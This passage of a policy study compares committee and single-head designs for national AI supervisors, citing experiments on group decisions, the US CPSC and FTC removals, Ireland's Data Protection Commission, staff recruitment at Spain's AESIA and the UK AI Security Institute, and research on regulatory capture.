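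The 45 per cent case is also possible. People who judge well in general can be wrong most of the time on a particular kind of question. A vendor might present excellent results from a test whose questions had leaked into the system's training data. Commissioners without technical training would probably tend to believe the results, and voting would make their mistake more likely to prevail.

A good specialist can also decide better alone than in a group. If one member is right 80 per cent of the time and the other four 60 per cent, a majority vote among the five is right about 75 per cent of the time. The government would do better letting the specialist decide, provided it could identify the specialist in advance.

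Condorcet's calculation also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a system was trained on the data its maker describes. How large a fine should be and how much error is tolerable in a tool that sorts asylum claims are partly matters of values. A group may still be the better choice for these decisions because it can represent several views, but the calculation does not support that choice.

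### Committees against individuals

Economists have compared committees with individuals in the laboratory, mostly because central banks set interest rates by committee. Alan Blinder had been vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, where committees struck him as slow to change course. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (working paper 2000, final version 2005), Blinder and Morgan tested whether groups are slower than individuals and whether they decide better.

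Their first experiment used 20 groups of five students, mostly Princeton undergraduates. Each student drew balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. At a random point within the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70–30 in favor of one color, and the student had to guess which. A correct guess earned 60 points, and the student lost one point for each draw made between the change and the guess. The students played 30 rounds alone and 60 as a group around one computer.

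The groups averaged 86.8 points out of 100 and the individuals 83.7. Groups guessed the wrong colour 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 15.7 per cent for individuals. Part of the gap in points came from early rounds, when players were still learning. Excluding the first ten rounds of each kind of play reduced the groups' advantage from 3.7 to 2.3 per cent.

Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of five independent judges, each right 84.3 per cent of the time, would be right 97 per cent of the time, but the groups were right 89.3 per cent of the time. The shortfall probably arose largely because the five students in each group watched the same draws, so a misleading set of draws misled all of them.

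The second experiment asked students with some training in economics to run a simulated economy for 20 quarters. They set the interest rate and tried to hold unemployment at 5 per cent and inflation at 2. At some point a lasting shock hit the economy, and the students had to distinguish it from random fluctuations. Groups scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3. The first change in interest rates went the wrong way in 9.5 per cent of group games and 15.7 per cent of individual ones.

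In both experiments, groups scored almost the same whether they needed a majority or unanimity to decide. Once three or four students agreed, the others almost always gave way at once. Blinder and Morgan also could not explain a group's results by the ability of its average, median or best player.

Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar game at the Bank of England, where a committee had replaced the finance minister as the single decision-maker in 1997. The players were 170 students from the London School of Economics, in 34 committees of five. In the committee rounds, each student entered an interest rate on a separate computer, and the program applied the median of the five.

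The committees scored 68 on average and the individuals 41. This gap overstates the committees' advantage, because the individual average includes the opening rounds, when many students barely understood the task. In the last four rounds, after the committee stage, students playing alone averaged 51, still far below the committees.

Much of the gain came from removing terrible decisions. Some individuals scored far below zero, whereas only one committee scored below zero in any round, and only just. One extreme vote has little effect on a median. But the committees also beat their own median player by about 13 points in those last four rounds, and Lombardelli and colleagues attribute part of the gain to members learning from each other's votes. Discussion had no measurable benefit, as committees that could discuss their decisions scored 67 and those that could not scored 69.

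In *Leadership in Groups*, a later experimental study, Blinder and Morgan found that groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one, and that groups of eight did only very slightly better than groups of four. A government designing a commission therefore has little experimental reason to prefer seven seats to five.

### From interest rates to AI systems

Some of a supervisor's work resembles the urn problem. Complaints about a chatbot may rise after its maker updates the model, and the supervisor must decide whether the product has changed or the rise is due to chance. Waiting brings more evidence but leaves users exposed. The experiments suggest that a group would get the answer right somewhat more often than one of its members alone.

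The experiments are weaker evidence for comparing a commission with a single-headed agency, because the students who played alone had nobody to consult, whereas a commissioner or minister has staff and can ask five experts for written opinions before deciding. A head who does this gets much of the benefit of pooling. The remaining difference is that the head can ignore the advice, while a commission's chair can be outvoted. In technically demanding cases, the best reason for a commission may be that it guards against one badly mistaken or stubborn person, since that is where the experiments show the clearest gains.

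The games also provided conditions that supervisors lack. Every player automatically received accurate figures, but an AI supervisor must get evidence from a company and interpret it. The students saw their scores and could improve within an hour, whereas a supervisor that wrongly clears a hiring tool may never find out, because rejected applicants rarely know why they were rejected. The students were also paid for correct answers and had no outside employer who might prefer a different one.

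Lombardelli and colleagues warn that their results can only be indicative of real policymaking, which is more complex and where discussion probably matters more. This seems right for AI cases, in which a lawyer and an engineer may each have information the other needs. The lawyer could not learn from the engineer's votes why a test was badly designed.

### Delay, deadlock and blame

Blinder and Morgan found that groups were no slower than individuals, but they measured speed by how many draws or quarters passed before a group or individual acted. They did not record clock time, and were quite certain that the groups took longer in actual time. A real commission must also find a date, circulate papers and wait for a quorum. For urgent cases, it may need a rule that lets its chair issue a temporary order for the members to confirm later.

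Deadlock is a particular risk when members divide along party lines, and an odd number of seats prevents ties only while all are filled. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five seats. When its former chair resigned in early 2025, as is customary after a change of president, two Republicans and two Democrats remained.

The usual remedy for a tied vote is to give the chair a casting vote. The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), as consolidated by Ireland's Law Reform Commission, does this for the country's data protection commissioners, and Poland and Germany give their chairs the same power. A casting vote keeps cases moving, but it makes the body somewhat more like a single-headed agency whenever the members split evenly.

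Groups also make it harder to know whom to blame. Alexander Hamilton, one of the main advocates of the US constitution, argued in the 1780s that having several people in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Chief Justice John Roberts quoted the phrase in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a US Supreme Court ruling on whether a president may dismiss FTC members. When a board clears a dangerous product, each member can point to the majority or to the staff paper that everyone followed, whereas a commissioner who decides alone is clearly responsible.

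Publishing each member's vote and reasons would restore much of that responsibility. It would also show a member's home institution how its delegate voted, which is a problem if that institution can recall the delegate at will, as Poland's act appears to allow.

Ex officio members usually have a full-time job already. They cost little and know their own sector, but they may have only an afternoon to read a file that engineers spent months compiling. They can then end up simply following the staff's judgement when they vote, as in the last row of the table. A commission can reduce this problem by paying them for a fixed number of days a month, or by having them sit only on cases that involve their sector.

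### When the seats are emptied

A commission should survive a change of government better than a single head. If members' terms end in different years, a new government inherits members it did not choose, some of whom remember old cases. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) was designed this way, but a government removed members instead of waiting for their terms to end.

The CPSC, which Congress created in 1972, sets safety standards for consumer products and recalls dangerous ones, so it is a close American counterpart to a European market surveillance authority. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), a law firm's blog, it has five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms for staggered seven-year terms, and it needs three for a quorum. Each term belongs to a seat, so a new member may serve only what is left of it. One member who took office in September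 2026 is filling a term that began in October 2024.

In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members without giving a cause. A federal court reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand in July while the litigation continued. That left two Republicans. Morrison Foerster's *It Takes Three to Quorum* explains that the law allows two members to act as a quorum for up to six months. But one of the two, Douglas Dziak, resigned on 22 August.

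Before leaving, Dziak voted with the acting chair, Peter Feldman, to delegate the commission's powers to Feldman. According to Keller and Heckman's *And Then There Was One*, the delegation covered rulemaking and civil and criminal enforcement. Congress had allowed the commission to delegate any power except that of issuing certain subpoenas. Feldman could use the delegated powers alone until a new member arrived, and would then need that member's agreement. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC a Commission of One and Priorities for the Year Ahead* (2025) concluded that the delegations essentially made the CPSC a single-administrator agency. No court had ruled on whether this was lawful when Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions* appeared.

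The administration also proposed to abolish the CPSC as a separate agency and move its work into the health department, under an assistant secretary. That would have turned a collegial commission into a ministry unit. The change needed an act of Congress, which made it harder than removing the commission's members, and the CPSC still exists.

Enforcement continued after the agency lost its quorum. Brien Lorenze, its executive director, told senators in June 2026 that monthly recalls had risen by 73 per cent on average since he arrived in March 2025. Lorenze was seeking a seat on the commission at the time, and a count of recalls does not show how serious the hazards were or which cases the agency left alone. But the figure weakens the idea that losing a quorum must paralyse a regulator. The loss did leave nobody inside the agency with the power to outvote its chair.

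The Senate confirmed Lorenze and Karen Sessions by 51 votes to 47 in August 2026. The CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced that the commission regained its quorum on 8 September, after more than a year without one. Thirty-one consumer and safety groups had opposed the appointments, arguing that the commission would lack balanced representation. The commission now has three members, the minimum for a quorum. Feldman's term ran out in October, and although the law allows him to stay for up to another year, his departure would put the quorum at risk again.

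The legal protection behind this design has since collapsed. In March 2025, Trump also dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that upheld this protection for the FTC.

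On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how officials use it and must therefore be able to dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, which the Court considered plainly executive work. Much of what the CPSC does is the same kind of work. Feldman welcomed the ruling in a CPSC statement the same day.

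The Court left open whether the central bank is different. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, in a separate decision that day, the Court found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a chance to argue her case before dismissing her. At the ordinary regulatory commissions, staggered terms now mostly determine when a seat becomes vacant if the president does nothing.

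EU law protects the heads and members of data protection authorities from early removal, as the Hungarian case showed, but that protection clearly covers only some AI supervision. For ordinary commercial systems, a commission's members may have to rely on their national statute and on national courts to enforce it. In Poland, replacing the four outside members would be enough to change the majority.

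### Ireland's move from one commissioner to three

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had one commissioner, Helen Dixon, when EU data protection law made it the lead supervisor for many of the world's largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. Ireland's 2018 data protection act allowed up to three commissioners, and the minister who introduced it called this a way to prepare for a heavier workload.

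By 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission was calling its structure "unsustainable and unfit for purpose", according to The Irish Times' *Two additional data protection commissioners to be appointed, McEntee confirms* (2022). A parliamentary committee recommended two more commissioners in 2021, and the government agreed in July 2022. The Government of Ireland's *Government approves expansion of the Data Protection Commission* explains that cases had become more numerous and complex, staff had grown from 110 in 2018 to 191 at the end of 2021, and other Irish regulators with large remits already had several commissioners. Better collective judgement was not among the main arguments. The civil liberties group ICCL welcomed the decision but also wanted an independent review of the regulator.

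The government expected the selection to take about six months, but it did not appoint the first two commissioners, Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland, until February 2024. The original plan had been for Dixon to stay on as chair, but by then she was leaving for the telecoms regulator. Sunderland had been a deputy commissioner, which gave the new leadership some continuity. The third commissioner, Niamh Sweeney, started in October 2025.

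It is too early to see what the extra commissioners have changed. Under Dixon alone, the regulator issued two-thirds of Europe's data protection fines in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *Two new data protection commissioners appointed* (2024). In 2024 it issued 11 inquiry decisions and €652 million in fines, according to its press release, reproduced in Dissent's *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* records that in 2025 it finished four large-scale inquiries and fined companies and public bodies about €531 million, including €530 million in one decision against TikTok. Inquiries of this size take years, so the new commissioners inherited many of the cases they decided.

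The everyday caseload is a little more informative. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* reports that the Data Protection Commission concluded 11,734 cases in 2025, up 12 per cent, while new cases rose 45 per cent to 16,160. Three commissioners can share the management of a large office, as the government intended, but they cannot process complaints faster than their 295 staff can.

According to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Jim O’Callaghan announces appointment of a third Commissioner for Data Protection*, these commissioners' office will soon take on market surveillance of certain high-risk AI systems, including some for law enforcement and biometrics. Hogan's three years as chair end in February 2027, ten months before the main requirements for those systems apply. The government intends the post to rotate among the commissioners.

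## Recruiting and keeping technical experts

Commissions and ministry units both rely on their staff to learn what an AI system does. A parliament can make a supervisor independent in one vote, but building a technical team takes years and depends on what its members could earn elsewhere.

### What one case demands

Investigating the complaint discussed earlier, that a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, takes several kinds of expertise. An engineer has to run the tool with the employer's settings and the same version of the underlying model, feed it applications, and record the scores. Someone trained in machine learning has to read the maker's records to see where the training data came from, how the maker measured errors before sale, and whether the test questions had leaked into the training data. A security specialist should check whether applicants can raise their ranking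 by hiding instructions in a CV. A lawyer has to gather all this in a form that will survive an appeal.

The case also needs a statistician. Suppose the tool shortlists 30 per cent of 400 men and 24 per cent of 400 women with equivalent qualifications. If it treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one test in 18, so the company could reasonably attribute the gap to random variation. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same percentages, the probability falls to about one in 400. With the smaller sample, a supervisor without a statistician might drop the case as unproven, or impose a fine and lose in court, when it should have collected more data.

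Hardly anyone has all these skills, so one serious case can occupy a small team for months. If the underlying model is updated, the team may have to start again.

### Spain's two-year recruitment round

The published record of a recruitment round at Spain's AESIA shows how pay scales and hiring rules determine who joins. The government approved 19 permanent posts by decree in July 2024. AESIA opened the competition in March 2025 with its *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión* (2025), which set annual pay at €91,800 for three advisers and €73,440 for the other 16 recruits.

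Those salaries are well above the average Spanish wage, but they reward technical experience poorly. A specialist in computing for AI needed a relevant degree, five years in the field and three years of designing and managing AI projects, but would earn the same as a general graduate, who needed only a degree and six months of related work. The communications adviser would earn €18,360 more than the computing specialist. Engineers could not negotiate these salaries, as they might with a private employer.

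The agency selected staff by competitive examination, with 60 per cent of the score based on a test on a published syllabus and 40 per cent on documented merits such as further degrees, experience and languages. This makes it hard for a minister to place a friend in the agency, but it also excludes gifted programmers without degrees and favours people with time to study over those with demanding jobs. Most applicants with foreign degrees first had to have them officially recognised in Spain.

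The process was also slow. The examination results came out in October 2025, and according to AESIA's *Relación de personas aspirantes propuestos para excluir del proceso selectivo* (2026), the board was still proposing exclusions in February 2026. The agency named the successful candidates on 1 July 2026, 15 months after the call and two years after the government approved the posts. They then had 20 working days to submit documents, and the agency, which by then had a new director, had a further month to sign contracts.

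AESIA filled 15 of the 19 posts, according to its *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión* (2026). One of the four empty posts was a graduate position reserved for a person with a disability. The other three were the adviser on regulated sectors, the specialist in industry, and the specialist in energy and the environment. AESIA found computing specialists and a mathematician, but nobody for the posts that required knowledge of a sector. Three posts are a small sample, but the requirements for the adviser suggest a reason. The job required eight years' experience in regulated sectors, a technical degree and advanced English, and people with that background may already earn as much in a bank or an energy company. The rules also prevented AESIA from adding an unfilled post to another profile.

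AESIA can also recruit through two quicker routes, but both draw on people the state already employs. In March 2025 it advertised posts that serving civil servants could fill by free appointment, in which managers choose without an examination (AESIA's *Resolución de 10 de marzo de 2025* (2025)). Under the agency's initial action plan, researchers who are already career civil servants can join temporarily, full-time or part-time. The plan also required the agency's list of posts to follow finance ministry criteria and stay within a ceiling on staff spending, so AESIA's separate legal personality did not free it from the state's ordinary pay controls.

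In February 2025 its parent ministry, the digital ministry, was also hiring temporary AI specialists and left the first selection to the public employment service (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Resolución de la Subsecretaría para la Transformación Digital*, 2025).

### How many people, and at what price

Published staff numbers are hard to compare because few of them separate engineers from lawyers and administrators.

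| Body | Staff | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's AESIA | About 30 in mid-2025, with 15 more selected in July 2026 | All staff; five of the 15 hold specialist posts in AI, computing or mathematics |
| Unit serving Poland's KRiBSI | 70 planned for 2027 | Expert posts |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 295 | All staff, nearly all for data protection |
| The EU's AI Office | More than 125 in early 2026 | All staff, including policy and research |
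| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 in October 2026 | Technical staff only |

If all 15 recruits took up their posts and nobody else joined or left, AESIA would have about 45 people, still well below the 70 planned in Poland.

The February draft behind that number provided about €6.2 million a year, according to interface. That is about €88,600 for each of the 70 posts. The act Poland adopted caps 2027 spending at 23.7 million zloty (about €5.6 million), or roughly €79,000 a post. That budget has to cover all the commission's costs, including its paid members, outside experts, and computing power for tests.

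If a quarter of the money goes on things other than the unit's staff, and the employer's social contributions add a fifth to each salary, a rough estimate of the average gross salary is €50,000, about two-thirds of what AESIA offers a specialist. If the ministry hired 50 people instead of 70, the average could rise to about €69,000. The act sets no number of staff, so the ministry could choose the smaller team, and for technical work it would probably be right to.

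Leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year before shares, which neither country can come close to matching. But most of the unit's work does not need those researchers. The statistician in the hiring case does not need experience training large models, and the unit is more likely to compete for her with Warsaw's banks and software firms than with AI companies. The pay gap matters most when the fault lies inside a general-purpose model, and in those cases the AI Office has the powers over the model's maker. National supervisors still need a few people skilled enough to ask the AI Office the right questions and judge the answers.

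Poland's impact assessment listed the shortage of people who combine expertise in AI, law and cybersecurity as a main risk to the plan, and the government then cut the budget meant to attract them.

### Why experts learn the job and stay

Pay explains only part of the problem, since governments have always employed some people who could earn more elsewhere. *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, presents a model of why such people work for government. In the model, some officials care about the policy they work on, and others care only about pay and effort. Each official decides whether to put in the effort to become an expert in a subject, and Gailmard and Patty assume that this expertise is useful only inside government. Legislators then decide how much freedom to give the officials.

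In the model, freedom to shape policy rewards only officials who care about policy, so only they have a reason to study. They also need job security, because they put in the effort now and influence policy over many later years.

Job security can determine whether an engineer finds it worthwhile to develop expertise. Suppose she would need at least four years of influence to justify the effort of mastering the testing of AI systems. If she has a 90 per cent chance each year of keeping her job and her influence for another year, she can expect ten years of influence, enough to justify the effort. If the chance is 70 per cent, she can expect little more than three years, which is too few.

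In the model, the people who make the effort to gain expertise are those with views about the policy, so legislators who want neutral experts get opinions along with the expertise. A supervisor staffed by engineers who accepted low pay because they worry about AI will be competent, but companies will have some grounds to suspect that it isn't neutral. Job security without influence over policy retains people who have no reason to learn.

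In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis followed the careers of US federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career officials left more often after a presidential election, particularly at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. These officials had job security, so they probably left because they expected to lose influence. The study also found some evidence that lower-ranking employees stayed longer because departures opened the way to promotion.

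Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) used a survey of federal executives to study effort as well as departures. Career officials who saw politics reducing their influence were more inclined to leave and less inclined to build their expertise. The answers are self-reported, and unhappy officials may be more likely to see political interference, so the survey cannot show whether the unhappiness or the perceived interference came first. It does capture reduced effort, which staff counts miss because they still include an engineer who has stopped learning.

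Both studies concern the United States, where a new president replaces several thousand officials. In most European ministries, a change of government replaces fewer. The risk is probably greatest where the minister is the supervisor, as in Hungary, or controls the staff, as in Poland, and smaller at a telecoms regulator whose head stays through an election.

AI experts also differ importantly from Gailmard and Patty's officials in that their skills are worth more outside government than inside it. Job security means less to an engineer who could find another job within a month. A supervisor can offer her mainly influence and interesting work, and the Spanish posts, though permanent, are weak in these respects. The general graduates' duties are almost entirely "support" for pilots, test environments, publicity and the supervision of AI systems. The specialists write technical reports, which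 is better, but they also build the agency's internal database and software.

Experts in Poland's unit may have more influence, since the commission can let ministry staff decide individual opinions in its name. But the commission's seven members, four of whom have other jobs, will decide the cases the unit's engineers have prepared. If the members regularly overrule good technical work without giving reasons, some of the best engineers will leave.

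### A department that did recruit

The UK AI Security Institute is the strongest counterexample to the common argument that ministries cannot hire AI experts because of civil service pay and procedures. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with no separate legal existence, and it tests the most powerful AI models before their release. Poland's digital ministry made a narrower form of the argument when it first proposed a separate bureau with its own budget, arguing partly that this was the way to secure high-level expertise.

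In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported having more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and was still expanding. According to DSIT's annual report, it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of March. No national supervisor under the AI Act has published anything comparable.

The institute managed this partly by paying outside the normal civil service scale. Its 2025 advertisements offered technical staff total packages of £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority, and about half of each package was an allowance on top of ordinary pay. The top figure is far below what the leading companies pay but far above anything AESIA can offer.

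The AI Security Institute also recruits by promising influence. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offers applicants work "in the heart of the UK government" with direct lines to the prime minister's office. This is the incentive Gailmard and Patty describe, and the careers of the institute's leaders make the promise believable. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team before joining the institute and became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She has since become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

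The same closeness to power makes the institute's leadership less stable. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to a senior post in the department, and Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported soon after the September 2025 reshuffle. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), its third set in little more than a year. The government kept both Ilott and Leung, but the institute lost Ilott entirely and part of Leung's time.

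A steady headcount is weak evidence that a unit keeps its technical staff. A unit could replace a third of them each year and still report a steady total of 100. Some who leave go to the companies whose models they tested.

The institute's budget also sets it apart. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That increase alone is more than twice the ten-year spending limit of Poland's commission. A small ministry that copied the British hiring rules without a similar budget would achieve much less.

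The most important difference between the institute and an AI Act supervisor is the work. The institute cannot demand a model, order a change or impose a fine, and it tests models by agreement with the companies. Its staff can therefore spend their time on research, the part of the job many scientists like best. An AI Act supervisor needs people who will also document a search, answer a company's lawyers and defend a measurement in court. The British experience does not show how many of the institute's researchers would have applied for that job.

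The lack of powers is becoming an issue in Britain too. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping the country in touch with the United States and China, but says its path is delicate now that calls for regulation are growing. Its parent department also runs a unit with up to £500 million to back British AI, and if the institute became an enforcer, it would have to compel companies that now cooperate voluntarily. Its engineers might welcome the extra influence, or they might miss the easy access that cooperation gives them.

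The British case still refutes the strong form of the claim, because a unit deep inside a ministry has recruited more technical staff than Spain's separate agency has employees. The British unit's advantage comes mostly from a great deal of money and the freedom to pay and choose people differently, both of which a government can give or refuse under either legal form. Poland has so far put its unit in the ministry without that freedom, and an exception for engineers would depend on the ministry's director general.

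### Sharing the few experts there are

A small authority that handles two AI cases a year cannot keep a statistician, an engineer and a security specialist busy. It can give its cases to a larger body or borrow experts when it needs them. Financial supervisors have the longest experience with the first option, because many countries merged their separate authorities for banks, insurers and markets.

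Richard Abrams and Michael Taylor argued in a 2000 International Monetary Fund paper that a merged supervisor can use scarce specialists more efficiently, which matters because the public sector always struggles to keep people with marketable skills. According to interface, a merger also lets one management order its divisions to share information, which separate agencies may be slow to do. But when Norway assigned the same examiners to banking and insurance, the loss of specialised knowledge outweighed the gain in consistency.

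Norway's mistake was in merging the specialists' jobs, not in bringing the specialists together. Its experience supports Ireland's plan to have one pool of engineers serve several fields while experts in medicine or credit stay in their own. AESIA's three vacant sector posts are a warning for Poland, because an authority that covers every field has to recruit sector experts as well as engineers.

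Germany has written the second option into law. Section 5 of the KI-MIG, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, sets up a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre provides expertise to other supervisors on complex decisions when they request it, and can bring in outside specialists. It offers training and testing recommendations, and works towards common answers to legal questions that arise in every sector. The authorities that approve testing laboratories can also ask it for help. For AI in machinery and some other products, the federal institute for occupational safety contributes expertise.

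The financial supervisor BaFin could therefore investigate a bank's credit software with its own examiners and borrow an engineer to test the model. BaFin would keep the case, which avoids the Norwegian problem. But the law provides this help only on request, and a supervisor with no engineers may not recognise that it has a technical problem. Section 5 sets no staffing level for the centre and no deadline for its answers, so the centre's value depends on how many people the Bundesnetzagentur can spare. Demand will also come in bursts. If an update to one popular model disrupted products in banking, medicine and hiring, all the supervisors would ask for the same engineers at once.

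France has run a similar service since 2020. The Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN), a team of data scientists attached to the economy ministry, builds tools and carries out analyses to help ministries and independent regulators deal with digital platforms. The government plans to give it a supporting role under the AI Act. Such a team can offer engineers more varied work than any one regulator can, which should help to keep them. But an independent authority may then base its case on tests by ministry employees, the kind of tie to a ministry that the Court of Justice objected to in Austria. The risk is smaller when the authority has its own staff who can check the work.

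Article 68 of the AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects mainly to support the AI Office. Under Article 69, member states can also call on these experts for their own enforcement, though they may have to pay for them. The KI-MIG allows German supervisors to do so, except those that oversee AI in journalism and advertising by media companies. Because the panel's members must be independent of AI providers, they can give a useful second opinion on a test that a company disputes. However, they have other careers and are poorly placed to spend three months examining a vendor's records.

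Supervisors have also begun to train one another. In September 2026 AESIA received officials from Poland and Lithuania in A Coruña to advise them on applying the AI Act, as part of the three countries' joint EU project (Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026)). Such visits cost little and can spread a good inspection method quickly, but they help a country only if the officials who attend are still in their posts when the main requirements for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027.

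## Capture by industry and by government

Researchers use the word capture for the steady bending of a regulator's decisions towards the interests of those it supervises. One way it can happen is through later jobs. An engineer who tests AI systems for a supervisor has skills that the makers of those systems want to hire, and the prospect of a job with one of them could make her lenient towards it, or could make her work harder to impress it. A company can also steer a supervisor by controlling what the supervisor learns about a product. Officials may come to share the company's outlook because they trained in the same places as its staff and talk to the same people. Pressure can also come from the supervisor's own government, which may want a domestic AI company to grow or may itself use the product under investigation.

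### What counts as proof

In his classic 1971 theory, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it to its own benefit. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers one euro each and brings five companies the resulting ten million euros. Each company has a good reason to hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly any customer will write a letter to save one euro.

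In 1991 the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole traced a regulator's power to do favours to its control of information. In their model, legislators rely on an agency for facts about a company, and the agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Suppose an official's test shows that a hiring tool is faulty, and the company would save €1 million if she hid the result. Secret favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so the company might have to spend €2 to give her something worth €1 to her. It could then offer her favours worth at most €500,000 to her, and legislators could keep her honest by making an honest report worth at least that much.

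They can also reduce what the company stands to gain. If a second body tests the same tool, hiding one result may be worth only €100,000 to the company, and the most it can offer falls to €50,000. Laffont and Tirole, who were studying price regulation, expected legislators to write contracts that made less of a company's profit depend on the agency's reports.

These theories show why capture is plausible, and many scholars went on to treat it as established. Stigler recommended working out the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it, but every regulation helps somebody, so that method nearly always suggests capture. Carpenter and Moss object to this habit in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) and discuss a famous example. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a railroad commission. Olney thought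 the commission would satisfy the public with almost nominal supervision and would adopt the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have since quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it records only a prediction by one man with an interest in the matter.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They also ask for evidence that the industry wanted the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They call capture weak if the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regulator. In the conclusion to their book, they suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture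 is far less common.

Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture may be too high. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, calls their definition exceptionally demanding because people rarely agree on what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss name only one American case that comes close, the board that once decided which airlines could enter which markets, and they have doubts even about that one.

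The delay to the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not pass the test for capture. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in a public letter to postpone parts of the act for two years. The Commission proposed a delay in November, and the 2026 reform largely gave the companies what they wanted. But late standards and missing supervisors were also reasons for a delay, and according to interface, the Polish government had made simpler digital rules a priority of its EU presidency before the companies wrote their letter. People also disagree about whether enforcing the requirements without standards would have served the public.

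### A job with the other side

Economists have studied officials' later jobs more precisely than the other routes to capture, because career records are available. The US Patent and Trademark Office is particularly suitable for this research because a single examiner decides each application, and supervisors mostly approve the decision without much checking. Within each technology, the office assigns applications to examiners almost at random, so examiners cannot pick easy ones from firms they favour.

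Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to their examiners and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted that firm 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents than they granted to other firms. Patents granted to a future employer received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker inventions through.

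An examiner might have liked the firm's work, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same postcode as the one that did. These firms were possible employers too, and the examiners had granted them 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Hope of a job therefore explains the leniency better than a liking for the firms' work. Tabakovic and Wollmann found no sign of explicit deals, and they do not conclude that the government should ban such moves. A ban could put talented people off joining the office, and the hope of a better job may also make examiners work harder.

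Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets, seem to respond to the hope of a private-sector job by becoming tougher. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts. About 31 per cent later joined private law firms. If those lawyers had been currying favour, their cases should have ended in lower damages, fewer criminal referrals and fewer charges against chief executives.

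The SEC lawyers who left for law firms won higher damages in cases that involved damages, and otherwise did about the same as their colleagues. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC were the toughest enforcers. Moving from the middle of the specialisation scale to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. Defence firms presumably want to hire people who have beaten their own lawyers. On some measures, however, future recruits to specialist firms were weaker enforcers if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff, which may be because contacts count for more than skill in those jobs.

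deHaan and colleagues could study only the cases that the SEC filed, because it does not publish the names of suspects it investigated and let go. A lawyer who dropped a good case to please a future employer would therefore not appear in the data.

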